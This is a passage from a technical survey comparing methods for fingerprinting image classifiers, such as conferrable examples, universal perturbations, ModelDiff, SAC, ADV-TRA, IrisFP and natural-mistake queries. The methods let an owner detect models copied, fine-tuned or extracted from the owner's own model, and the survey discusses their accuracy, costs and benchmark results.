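$$H\big(1, \max_t E_t(x')\big) - H\big(P(x_0), P(x')\big) + H\big(P(x'), A(x')\big)$$

where $x_0$ is the starting picture, $x'$ is the altered one, and $P$ stands for the protected model's probabilities. $H$ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when two predictions disagree. The first part of the formula shrinks as the score of the best class rises. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards changes that move the protected model away from its original answer. The third keeps the derived models' average answer close to the protected model's.

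Lukas and colleagues weighted the three parts equally, but in a separate test, giving the first part ten times the weight of the others raised the average score from 0.40 to 0.49. The search failed when the first part had too little weight.

The owner records whatever label the protected model gives the finished picture, without picking a target class in advance. The owner then balances the labels across the fingerprint. No pixel may change by more than a set amount, $\varepsilon$.

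Finally, the owner discards every query that scores below 0.95 on the local models. With 18 models of each kind, one wrong answer lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, so a query passes only if all 36 models behave as intended.

### How well conferrable queries work

The queries score much better on the models used to find them than on new ones. On the local models, the scores were nearly perfect. Lukas and colleagues then tried 100 queries, made with a very small $\varepsilon$, on five derived and five independent models that the search had not used. The derived models gave the target label 85% of the time and the independent ones 42% of the time, so the average score was 0.85 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.49. The search had partly adapted to peculiarities of its 36 models, and Lukas and colleagues think a larger set would help.

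Larger alterations made matters worse:

| Largest pixel change $\varepsilon$ | Matches, derived models | Matches, independent models | Conferrability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 0.24 |

As with IPGuard's $k$, a stronger alteration makes both derived and independent models match more often. Here the derived models could gain at most 15 percentage points, while the independent ones gained 33. Faint alterations therefore work better for an owner, and they also make the queries harder for a host to detect.

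A score of 0.49 per query can be enough for verification, which uses many queries and needs only a dependable gap between derived and independent models. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the average gap was about 30 percentage points. With 100 queries, Lukas and colleagues reached an AUC of 1.0 on ten unseen derived and independent models, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. The fingerprint also recognised derived models with different designs and models trained only on the protected model's top label. However, an extracted model could escape detection if the thief used adversarial training.

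The perfect AUC comes from a small and fairly easy test. The local models used the same training data as the protected model, and the suspects were retrained on the same collection of pictures. Even if a test raised no false alarms on ten independent models, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%, since a test with that rate still has a 5% chance of clearing all ten.

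A second experiment used a harder task with 100 classes from ImageNet32, a collection of ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. This time the 14 derived and 15 independent local models had several designs. Models retrained on the protected model's labels matched on 76% to 99% of the queries, and models from three published extraction attacks matched on 90% to 98%. Independent models matched on 34% to 61%. A threshold of 70% would have separated the two groups, but the lowest match rate among derived models was only 15 points above the highest among independent ones.

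### Why independent models match so often

A network guessing at random among ten classes would match on about 10% of the queries. The independent CIFAR-10 models matched on more than half at $\varepsilon = 0.025$, and Lukas and colleagues offer two explanations.

One is that some mistakes are more likely than others. The search's most common pairs of starting and ending classes were similar ones, such as cat and dog, or car and truck. A small alteration that makes an independent model misclassify a cat will often make it answer dog too, because dog is the most likely mistake. For such pairs, the match rate expected by chance is closer to 50% than to 10%. IPGuard worked best when it aimed for the class with the lowest logit, which independent models seldom choose by accident. Conferrable queries can't easily do the same, because their alterations have to be small, and a small alteration can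 hardly make a model mistake a cat for a truck.

The other explanation is that networks trained on the same pictures tend to share weaknesses. Lukas and colleagues found that independent models trained on CINIC, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, matched the fingerprint much less often than independent models trained on CIFAR-10. But models extracted with CINIC pictures matched more often than those extracted with CIFAR-10 pictures, although they were about two percentage points less accurate. The test is therefore most reliable when the suspect's operator used different pictures from the owner's, and least reliable when a competitor has honestly trained a model on the same public collection.

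### One alteration for every picture

The methods so far compute a separate alteration for each picture. Peng and colleagues instead use a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that makes a network change its answer on most pictures. Formally, a pattern $v$ is universal for a model $f$ if

$$\Pr_x\left[f(x + v) \neq f(x)\right] \ge 1 - \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|v\|_2 \le \xi$$

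Here $f(x)$ is the label, $\delta$ is the share of pictures on which the pattern may fail, and $\xi$ is the limit on the pattern's size. In the experiments, the patterns changed the protected model's answer on more than 80% of pictures.

Such patterns exist because the boundary faces in similar directions near many pictures. Changing pictures of a cat, a ship and a horse in one of those directions can move all three across the boundary. A network has many universal patterns, and earlier research found that they occupy a low-dimensional subspace, which has far fewer directions than the full space of pictures. This subspace also covers most of the directions in which the boundary faces.

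Peng and colleagues expected extracted models to share these directions. Extraction moves individual points of the boundary, but a network that imitates the protected model's answers across the whole task should keep its general layout. To check, they computed universal patterns for protected, derived and independent models that classify pictures of clothing (a collection called Fashion-MNIST). They took the principal directions $w_1, \dots, w_r$ of the protected model's patterns and measured how strongly each model's patterns point along them. If $p_i$ are the patterns of the protected model and $s_i$ those of the suspect, the inconsistency between them is

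$$\sum_{m=1}^{r}\Big(\sum_i (s_i \cdot w_m)^2 - \sum_i (p_i \cdot w_m)^2\Big)^2$$

It was three times smaller for derived models than for independent ones.

An owner can't compute this for a real suspect, because finding a model's universal patterns normally requires its weights. But the owner can test a pattern from the protected model on the suspect. The owner sends a picture $x$, then the same picture with the pattern added, $x + v$, and records both answers. If the suspect derives from the protected model, the pattern should sharply reduce the suspect's confidence in the original class.

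Peng and colleagues do this for 100 pictures. To cover different parts of the boundary, they sort the training pictures into 100 clusters by how the protected model represents them internally, and take one picture from each cluster.

The owner uses an additional network, the encoder, to turn the 200 answers into a short list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, rather than simply counting how often the label changes. The owner trains the encoder on answers from the protected model, five derived models and five independent ones. The training method, contrastive learning, teaches it to make arrows from the protected and derived models point the same way and arrows from independent models point elsewhere. Eleven models would be far too few examples, so the owner makes 200 versions of each model's record of answers by drawing different pictures from the clusters, which gives 2,200 records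 to train on.

To check a suspect model, the owner measures the cosine similarity between its arrow and the protected model's, which is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The table shows the average similarities, which varied with the suspect model's design, and the resulting AUCs.

| Dataset | Similarity, derived models | Similarity, independent models | AUC | IPGuard's AUC |
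|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

Both the universal pattern and the encoder contribute to this result. When Peng and colleagues replaced the pattern with separate adversarial alterations of about the same size and kept the rest of the method, the scores of derived and independent models moved closer together. The gap remained when the suspect service returned only its top result, and they take this as a sign that a label alone would be enough.

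Peng and colleagues write that an owner can prove theft with 20 fingerprints, but each fingerprint records 200 answers, so the test takes about 4,000 queries. These would cost 40 cents at Amazon's 2018 price, but a host is more likely to notice 4,000 queries than 100.

A positive result from their statistical test also proves less than its success rate suggests. The test flagged every derived model, but it only checks whether the suspect's 20 records are significantly more similar to the protected model's than independent models' records are on average. Some independent models are bound to be more similar than average, and with enough records the test could flag them over a small difference. The size of the similarity is better evidence than the significance level.

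Later comparisons were much less favourable. Yang and colleagues found that the universal-perturbation method had the highest AUC of the earlier schemes on distilled CIFAR-10 models, at only 0.679. It caught 73% of the distilled models and wrongly flagged 30% of the independent ones. Geng and colleagues tested six kinds of modification together on CIFAR-10 and measured AUCs of 0.732 for universal perturbations and 0.675 for IPGuard.

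Several differences could explain the drop from 1.0. Yang and colleagues compared schemes by matching rate, a count of labels, so they may have left out the encoder, which is a large part of the method. They also used a different form of extraction to make their derived models. Shared training data is a less likely cause, because Peng and colleagues varied the overlap between the training sets of protected and independent models from 0% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST and saw no effect. Neither of the later comparisons included conferrable examples, so it is unclear how well that method's perfect score would hold up.

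### What the local models cost

IPGuard needs only the protected model to make its queries, but both methods designed to detect extraction require the owner to train other models first. Lukas and colleagues trained 36 for CIFAR-10, which Peng and colleagues say takes a huge amount of computation. The method by Peng and colleagues needs ten, but computing its universal pattern is also slow, taking almost five hours for a ResNet-18 in tests by Yang and colleagues.

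Training 36 models is affordable for a small image classifier, but Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that a company that spent most of its budget training one model may not be able to afford even one more run. They regard the local models as a one-time investment and point out that an owner who tried several designs will already have some of them.

The owner can reuse only some of the models needed to make the fingerprint. Independent models work for every new version of the protected model, and Yang and colleagues suggest downloading them. However, a downloaded model trained on other pictures is easy to tell apart from the protected one, so it does little to prepare the fingerprint for the hardest case, a competitor's model trained on the same data. Derived models depend on the protected model's answers, so the owner has to train new ones whenever those answers change. Yang and colleagues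 expect this to take fewer resources than training from scratch.

Reusing an encoder for another protected model may reduce both. Peng and colleagues trained an encoder for one protected model and applied it to a second, independent one on Fashion-MNIST. Models derived from the second model had an average similarity to it of 0.85, compared with 0.33 for independent models. This gap of 0.52 is smaller than the gap of at least 0.77 achieved by encoders trained for the model being protected, but reuse would not require any new local models.

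The number of local models an owner needs depends on how they are used. AnaFP, which only estimates a few quantities from them, needs about six of each kind. Geng and colleagues use nine of each to pick the most distinctive queries from a larger set. The search for conferrable examples adjusts every pixel to suit the local models, so it can overfit to them more easily. Even with 18 of each kind, its scores on local and unseen models differed greatly.

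## What do patterns across many answers add?

Most of the tests described so far count matching labels, one query at a time. Xu, Wang and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this approach in *United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (NeurIPS 2024). Even a small shift of the boundary can change a query's label, and the changed label does not show how far the boundary moved. The queries also test only a tiny part of the boundary, so an independent model may happen to agree with the protected one on many of them.

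Several methods use the relationships between answers. ModelDiff and SAC compare a model's answers with one another, so they work even if the suspect model's classes differ from the protected model's. ADV-TRA and IrisFP still compare the suspect's labels with the protected model's, but they evaluate queries in groups.

### Distances between paired answers

If a thief retrains a stolen animal classifier to recognise flowers, it no longer outputs "cat" or "dog", so the owner can't match its labels to the original's. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how much a model's output changes when someone alters a picture, a measure that doesn't depend on the class names.

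The owner starts with ordinary photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and makes an altered version $x_i'$ of each. A search picks alterations that change the protected model's answers as much as possible and also make the answers to the altered pictures differ from one another. For each pair, the owner then calculates the distance between a model's two answers, treated as lists of probabilities:

$$v_i = 1 - \cos\big(f(x_i), f(x_i')\big)$$

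The list $(v_1, \dots, v_n)$ is the model's decision distance vector. Its length depends only on the number of pairs, so the owner can compare vectors from models with different classes. The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

Take three pairs of pictures. On the first, the protected model's probabilities for its two classes go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), which gives a distance of about 0.8. The full vectors might be:

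| Model | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Similarity to protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected animal classifier | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Derived flower classifier | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Independent model | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

For the flower classifier, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{0.90} \times \sqrt{0.56}} = \frac{0.70}{0.71} \approx 0.99$$

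The flower classifier reacts a little less strongly than the protected model to the first and third pairs, but in nearly the same proportions. The independent model reacts to a different pair.

A high similarity alone does not show that one model derives from another. The distances are never negative, and two unrelated models that react equally strongly to every pair would have a similarity of 1. Li and colleagues therefore collect reference models that do not derive from the protected one and set the threshold at the highest similarity among them.

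ModelDiff recognised 132 of 144 pairs of related models and missed only the 12 in which a thief had copied the model into a different architecture by extraction.

### Correlations between all answers

Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, extend the comparison from selected pairs to every pair of queries. Their method is called SAC, short for sample correlation. If $o_i$ is a model's answer to query $i$, the owner fills a table with the similarities

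$$C_{ij} = \cos(o_i, o_j)$$

and does the same for the suspect. The distance between the two models is the average difference between the tables:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|C^{\text{suspect}}_{ij} - C^{\text{protected}}_{ij}\right|$$

A distance below a threshold counts as evidence of copying. With 100 queries, the table contains 4,950 different pairs. Together they describe how the model groups the pictures, but they are not separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same 100 answers.

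Ordinary photographs are poor inputs for this comparison, because every accurate model gives similar answers for two photographs of cats. Guan and colleagues instead use either photographs that the protected model and models extracted from it all get wrong, or images made by pasting a patch of one training picture into another. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) applies the same comparison to face-recognition models.

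This grouping may survive a change of task because of the way classifiers work. The earlier layers turn a picture into an internal description, a list of numbers $h$. The last layer multiplies $h$ by a table of weights $W$ to get the class scores. A thief who adapts the model to a new task has to replace $W$, but for any replacement

$$\|Wh_1 - Wh_2\| \le \|W\|\,\|h_1 - h_2\|$$

where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a difference. Two pictures with nearly the same description therefore still get similar scores, unless the new weights are very large.

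Two pictures that the original network distinguished may get the same answer from a new last layer, because that layer may ignore the feature that set them apart. If the thief also retrains the earlier layers, the descriptions those layers produce change too. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of the pattern survives.

Guan and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. When they could read the suspect's probabilities, SAC separated the retrained models perfectly from independent ones, whether they had retrained every layer or only the last. Retraining every layer is the more realistic case, since it gave an accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 34% for retraining only the last layer and 72.4% for independent models.

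### DeepJudge's family of distances

*Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes a broader approach. Its testing framework, DeepJudge, defines six distances between the protected model and the suspect, and the owner measures as many as the available access allows.

Two of the six distances can be measured through a public interface. The robustness distance compares how often each model classifies adversarial examples correctly, which requires only the predicted labels. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the probabilities that the two models return for the same input, so it can be used only if the interface reveals them.

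The other four require access to the suspect model's internals. DeepJudge compares how strong the outputs of single neurons are and whether those outputs exceed an activation threshold, and it makes the same two comparisons for whole layers. These distances are useful when, for instance, a court orders a company to hand over its model or the model ships inside an app. They also require the two networks to have corresponding neurons, which is not the case when an extracted model has a different design.

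Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.70 for DeepJudge on CIFAR-10, below IPGuard's 0.77. But they used only queries from standard adversarial attacks, so the result provides little evidence about the internal distances.

### Chains of pictures that cross the boundary

Xu and colleagues replace the single query with a chain of pictures, which they call an adversarial trajectory. The first pictures in the chain are only slightly altered and keep their original label, while later ones lie further and further into another class. Their method, ADV-TRA, builds the chain one step at a time:

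$$x_{i+1} = x_i - s_i \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_i)\big)$$

Here $L$ is a penalty that falls as the protected model's output moves towards the target class. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows which way to change each pixel, as in IPGuard's search, and $s_i$ is the step size.

Ordinary attacks use a fixed step length, so they may cross the boundary after two steps for one picture and fifty for another. ADV-TRA shortens all the steps if the chain crosses too early and lengthens them if it crosses too late, until the chain crosses at exactly the planned step. A further penalty makes each step about nine tenths as long as the one before, so the pictures are closer together near the boundary. The chain then continues into the new class with the same step lengths in reverse order.

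A simplified chain shows how this locates the boundary. Suppose the steps are 4, 2 and 1, then 1, 2 and 4, all in one direction, and the protected model switches from cat to dog at a distance of 6.5:

| Distance from the starting picture | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model, boundary at 6.5 | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | none |
| Modified copy, boundary at 9 | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | 2 of 6 |
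| Independent model, boundary at 20 | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 4 of 6 |

A single query at a distance of 7 would have failed on both the copy and the independent model. The chain shows that the copy's boundary has moved slightly, while the independent model's boundary is somewhere else entirely. The mutation rate is the share of labels that changed, and a suspect matches the chain if this rate is below one half.

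An independent model could also have a boundary near 9 and so match this chain. ADV-TRA therefore connects several stretches, so that the last picture of the cat-to-dog stretch is also the first picture of a dog-to-frog stretch. Chains that crossed only one boundary sometimes performed worse than universal perturbations, but results improved sharply as Xu and colleagues increased the number of classes from two to six.

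For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each chain had ten stretches of four pictures. A full test with 100 chains therefore takes 4,000 queries, as many as the universal-perturbation test.

### Detection and false alarms with ADV-TRA

The following table shows some results on CIFAR-10. The figures under each method are the share of queries on which the suspect model matched or, for ADV-TRA, the share of whole chains on which it matched.

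| Suspect | Mutation rate | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | Universal perturbation | ADV-TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, all layers fine-tuned | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Copy, last layer reset and all layers retrained | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Copy, 80% of weights pruned | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Copy, adversarially trained | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
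| Independent, same design and training data | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Independent, different design and data | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

ADV-TRA was the only method that scored every type of copy higher than every type of independent model. Its AUC was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on ImageNet. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 88% of the derived models on ImageNet, compared with 46% for universal perturbations.

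Voting within each chain accounts for some of the separation between copies and independent models. The adversarially trained copies agreed with the protected model on 61% of the individual pictures, while the closest independent models agreed with it on 29%, a gap of 32 percentage points. Counting whole chains widened the gap to 47 points, because most chains on which an independent model matched only a minority of the labels no longer counted toward its agreement.

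The lead over the older methods may be smaller than it looks in the table. IPGuard matched independent models of the same design on 63% of its queries in this comparison, but Cao and colleagues never saw more than 9% in their own tests. A difference this large probably comes from how each team set up the queries.

The suspects in this table also started from the protected model's weights. Xu and colleagues tested extraction separately, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect test. On CIFAR-100, ADV-TRA scored 0.90 and 0.93 against two extraction attacks. Against an attacker who had only labels and no images, it scored 0.67, while universal perturbations scored 0.51.

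Geng and colleagues found ADV-TRA much weaker when they limited every method to 200 queries. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.799, still the best of the earlier methods they tested. At 40 pictures per chain, 200 queries would cover only five chains, which may have been too few for the method to work well.

Geng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.025 for adversarial training, which a small budget does not explain. Almost every adversarially trained copy matched less often than almost every independent model. According to Guan and colleagues, this can happen because adversarial training teaches a copy to keep its original answer when somebody alters a picture, so the copy can resist the fingerprint better than an ordinary independent model does. The two teams' results for this attack differ so much that an owner can't rely on either figure.

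### Groups of queries where boundaries meet

IrisFP, by Geng and colleagues, tests small groups of queries near the point where the regions of all the classes meet. For a classifier with $C$ classes, it alters a picture until the protected model gives the target class a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{C} + \tau$$

and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes and $\tau = 0.2$, the target gets 0.30 and each of the others about 0.078.

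Labels change too easily at the meeting point, so IrisFP keeps a distance from it that is set by $\tau$. Choosing $\tau$ involves the same trade-off for which Yang and colleagues calculate limits.

At this place, the target class has a probability of 0.30 and each of its nine rivals has 0.078. The gap between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the target leads each rival by $\ln(0.30/0.078) \approx 1.35$. With only two classes and the same probability gap, the probabilities would be 0.61 and 0.39, and the lead would be just 0.45. A thief's modifications therefore have to shift the logits about three times as far for a given rival to overtake the target, although any of the nine rivals could do so.

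IrisFP next makes slightly different versions of each picture, aimed at randomly chosen classes. Five pictures form a composite fingerprint. An independent model may match one expected label by accident, but it is less likely to match all five, such as dog, ship, frog, dog and truck.

The owner then tests the composite fingerprints on nine derived and nine independent local models. For each fingerprint, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_I$ be the average matching rates of the two groups and $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_I$ their standard deviations. IrisFP ranks the fingerprints by

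$$d = \frac{\mu_D - \mu_I}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_I^2)}}$$

a measure called Cohen's d, which is large when the groups are far apart and each is consistent. It keeps the 40 best and gives each its own threshold:

$$\theta = \frac{\mu_D/\sigma_D + \mu_I/\sigma_I}{1/\sigma_D + 1/\sigma_I}$$

Suppose derived models match on 80% of a fingerprint's pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and independent models match on 20%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $d = 0.6/0.158 \approx 3.8$ and the threshold is $\theta = (8 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 0.6$. This is two standard deviations from each average, and the formula always puts the threshold the same number of standard deviations from both. A suspect therefore passes a fingerprint if it matches on at least three of the five pictures. The owner then counts how many of the 40 fingerprints the suspect passes. A cutoff just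 under half worked best.

Geng and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones matter. On CIFAR-10, single pictures near the meeting point gave an AUC of 0.691, barely more than IPGuard's 0.675. Keeping only the most distinctive pictures raised this to 0.748, grouping them raised it to 0.812, and adding the individual thresholds raised it to 0.893. The location of the pictures therefore explains very little of the improvement over IPGuard, most of which comes from selection, grouping and thresholds.

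Grouping also has a limit, because larger groups leave the owner with fewer separate votes. With 200 queries on CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.872 for 100 groups of two, 0.916 for 40 groups of five, and 0.842 for ten groups of 20. Using more than 200 queries hardly helped.

### IrisFP under each modification

The next table gives AUCs for two protected models, a compact network called MobileNet-V2 and a larger transformer. All methods had 200 queries.

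| Modification | IPGuard, CIFAR-10 | ADV-TRA, CIFAR-10 | IrisFP, CIFAR-10 | IPGuard, transformer | ADV-TRA, transformer | IrisFP, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.951 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.923 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Pruning | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.692 | 0.765 | 0.829 |
| Distillation | 0.622 | 0.780 | 0.712 | 0.585 | 0.409 | 0.656 |
| Adversarial training | 0.481 | 0.214 | 0.978 | 0.606 | 0.901 | 0.939 |
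| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.942 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.864 | 0.801 | 0.766 |
| Adding noise, then fine-tuning | 0.934 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.948 |

On CIFAR-10, IrisFP's advantage over ADV-TRA comes entirely from adversarially trained copies. Averaged over the other five modifications, ADV-TRA scores 0.95 and IrisFP 0.93. IrisFP selects its fingerprints using local models that include adversarially trained copies, so it can discard queries that fail on them. ADV-TRA doesn't do this, but an owner could probably improve it by testing its chains on the same local models.

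Protection against adversarial training also varies with the task. For ResNet-18, IrisFP's AUC under this attack was 0.929 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet, which is close to guessing. Distilled copies also remain hard to detect. On the transformer, IrisFP scored highest of all the methods, but its score of 0.656 would still leave an owner with many missed thefts or false alarms.

IrisFP took 62 minutes to prepare for a ResNet-18, including the training of local models, compared with 32 minutes for ADV-TRA.

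### What happens when a host returns only labels

ADV-TRA and IrisFP lose nothing if the suspect's service hides its probabilities, because both use only the top label. ModelDiff and SAC were designed for richer answers:

| Method | Answers needed from the suspect | Change of task |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | Probabilities or raw scores | Works with different classes |
| SAC | Probabilities; labels suffice for the same task | Works with different classes if probabilities are available |
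| ADV-TRA | Labels | Needs the same classes |
| IrisFP | Labels | Can use only the classes that both models share |

When the probabilities are hidden, every distance in ModelDiff becomes 0 or 1, depending on whether the alteration changed the label. If all $n$ alterations change the protected model's label and $k$ of them change the suspect's, the cosine similarity is $\sqrt{k/n}$. It depends only on how many alterations change the suspect's label, not on which pictures they worked on or what the new labels were.

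SAC keeps more of its pattern. Guan and colleagues turn each label into an artificial set of probabilities, with most of the weight on the reported class and the rest spread evenly. For ten classes with a tenth of the weight spread out, two pictures have a similarity of 1 if their labels match and 0.02 if they differ. The table then records only which pictures share a label. This is still useful, and it would stay the same if the host renamed all the classes, which would ruin a matching rate.

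In tests that used only labels, SAC still had an AUC of 1.0 for fine-tuning, pruning and all three kinds of extraction. After transfer to the ten CIFAR-100 classes, its AUC was 0.9 if the thief had retrained only the last layer and 0.0 if the thief had retrained every layer.

An AUC of 0.0 is worse than guessing because the stolen models looked less like the protected model than independent models did. Guan and colleagues attribute the failure to the large changes in the earlier layers, which explains why the resemblance disappeared but not why the order reversed. With only five models of each kind, the reason for the reversal is hard to establish.

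All four methods therefore have difficulty identifying a stolen model if the thief adapts it to a new task and returns only labels. ADV-TRA has no common classes to compare, and Geng and colleagues expect IrisFP to get worse as fewer classes overlap. Hiding the probabilities does little to reduce the model's usefulness to customers who only want to know what is in the picture.

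## Do adversarial queries work better than ordinary inputs?

Most of the queries described so far are pictures that the owner has altered, sometimes after hours of computation. But every classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary photographs, and an owner can find these mistakes by running the model once over a labelled test set. Godinot and colleagues used unaltered, misclassified photographs as a fingerprint and identified stolen models about as well as the best adversarial schemes they tested, and sometimes better.

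The Anna Karenina heuristic (AKH) is named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Accurate classifiers all label a clear photograph of a cat "cat", but their mistakes differ more, since one may take a blurred cat for a frog and another may take it for a dog. The owner therefore sends the suspect model photographs that the protected model gets wrong, and counts how often the suspect model gives the same wrong label.

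### A guarantee for natural mistakes

Godinot and colleagues proved a guarantee for AKH. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the protected model, $a'$ the accuracy of the suspect, and $d$ the share of ordinary photographs on which their labels differ. An exact copy repeats every mistake, so the test always flags it. For any other suspect, the probability that it gives a different label on a randomly chosen mistake of the protected model is at least

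$$\frac{d - (1 - a')}{1 - a}$$

If a protected model and a suspect model are each 90% accurate on 1,000 photographs and disagree on 150 of them, then $a = a' = 0.90$ and $d = 0.15$. Whenever they disagree and the protected model is right, the suspect must be wrong. The suspect makes only 100 mistakes, so this accounts for at most 100 of the 150 disagreements. At least 50 must therefore be among the 100 photographs that the protected model gets wrong. The probability that the suspect gives a different label is at least 0.5 on one of those photographs, compared with 0.15 on a random photograph.

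The difference grows quickly with the number of queries. If the queries are independent, this suspect has at most a 0.5¹⁰ chance (about one in a thousand) of repeating all ten mistakes, but about a 20% chance of matching the protected model on all ten random photographs.

The bound is also conservative. Both models in the example make 100 mistakes, so the number of photographs that only the suspect gets wrong equals the number that only the protected model gets wrong. At least half of the 150 disagreements must therefore be on photographs the protected model gets wrong, which raises the bound from 0.5 to 0.75.

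However, the guarantee only separates exact copies from all other models, including fine-tuned copies. A fine-tuned copy will pass for an exact one only if fine-tuning has changed few labels. If it changed the labels of 30 of the 1,000 photographs (3%), at most 30 of the 100 mistakes can have changed, so the copy still matches on at least 70. If it changed 15% of the labels, the copy is subject to the same bound as an independent model. Experiments have to show which case is more common.

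### Splitting a scheme into three parts

To find out why such a simple method keeps up with much more complicated ones, Godinot and colleagues divided fingerprinting schemes into three parts:

| Part | What the owner decides | Options in existing schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Which inputs to send | Random photographs, adversarial examples, natural mistakes, or many variations of one photograph |
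| Representation | How to record the answers | The answers themselves, distances between paired answers, or similarities between all answers |
| Detection | How to compare the two records | A distance with a threshold, or a trained classifier |

IPGuard uses adversarial examples and compares only the predicted labels. ModelDiff also uses adversarial examples but records the distance between a model's outputs for each pair of inputs. SAC can use ordinary inputs that the model misclassifies, and it measures the similarities between all the outputs. Papers usually present the choice of inputs and the way of comparing outputs as a single method, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a good result.

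Godinot and colleagues split these three schemes and a fourth, ZestOfLIME, which makes many variations of each photograph, into parts and recombined them in about 100 new ways. Many of the combinations performed worse than the original schemes, but IPGuard improved when its search started from photographs that the protected model already got wrong. In one benchmark, this change increased the share of stolen models it detected by ten percentage points, at the same rate of false alarms. Natural mistakes can therefore be used as starting points for adversarial queries, as well as in place of them.

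Most schemes stopped improving after 50 queries on one benchmark and 100 on the other. ModelDiff and SAC got worse between 100 and 400 queries. Godinot and colleagues suspect that with more queries, the patterns of any two models start to look alike, whether or not one derives from the other.

### Results on two benchmarks

The comparison used two existing collections of models, ModelReuse and SACBench. Li and colleagues built ModelReuse to test ModelDiff. It contains more than a hundred models, made from large pretrained networks by methods such as pruning and extraction, and the comparison used those that classify flowers or dog breeds. SACBench comes from Guan and colleagues' tests of SAC, and its models classify CIFAR-10 images.

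The next table shows the share of derived models that each scheme detected with 100 queries, at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of the independent models. In the last column, the thief trained a new network on the protected model's labels and also used adversarial training.

| Scheme | Exact copy | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Extracted from probabilities | Extracted from labels | Extracted from labels, adversarial |
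|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| IPGuard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| ModelDiff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| ZestOfLIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| AKH | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Every scheme detected all the exact and fine-tuned copies, even when the queries were random photographs, most of which any accurate classifier gets right. The adversarial schemes did slightly better on pruned copies, scoring 0.94 against 0.91 for AKH.

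The two schemes that use natural mistakes did best on extracted models. An extracted model learns from the protected model's answers to ordinary photographs, so it also learns the mistakes in those answers. The answers contain much less information about how the protected model responds to artificially altered pictures, so IPGuard's queries test behaviour that the extracted model had little chance to learn.

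Adversarial training widens the gap between IPGuard and fingerprints made from unaltered inputs that the network misclassifies, because it teaches a network to ignore small alterations like those IPGuard makes. After adversarial training, IPGuard detected 2% of the stolen models, a lower rate than the 5% of independent models it was allowed to flag wrongly.

SAC outscored AKH on models copied through label extraction, 0.59 to 0.46, which suggests that comparing all the answers with one another helps beyond a good choice of queries. Naturally misclassified inputs work better than IPGuard's queries here, but they are still unreliable, since both schemes missed at least four in ten of these models.

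### Why the benchmarks favour some schemes

A benchmark can't rank schemes on tasks where they all score 1.00, and including those tasks in an average makes every scheme look better than it is. Godinot and colleagues consider most of the tasks in both collections solved. They regard detecting extraction as a fundamentally different problem from detecting a slightly modified copy, because extraction is harder to detect and takes the thief a very different amount of effort.

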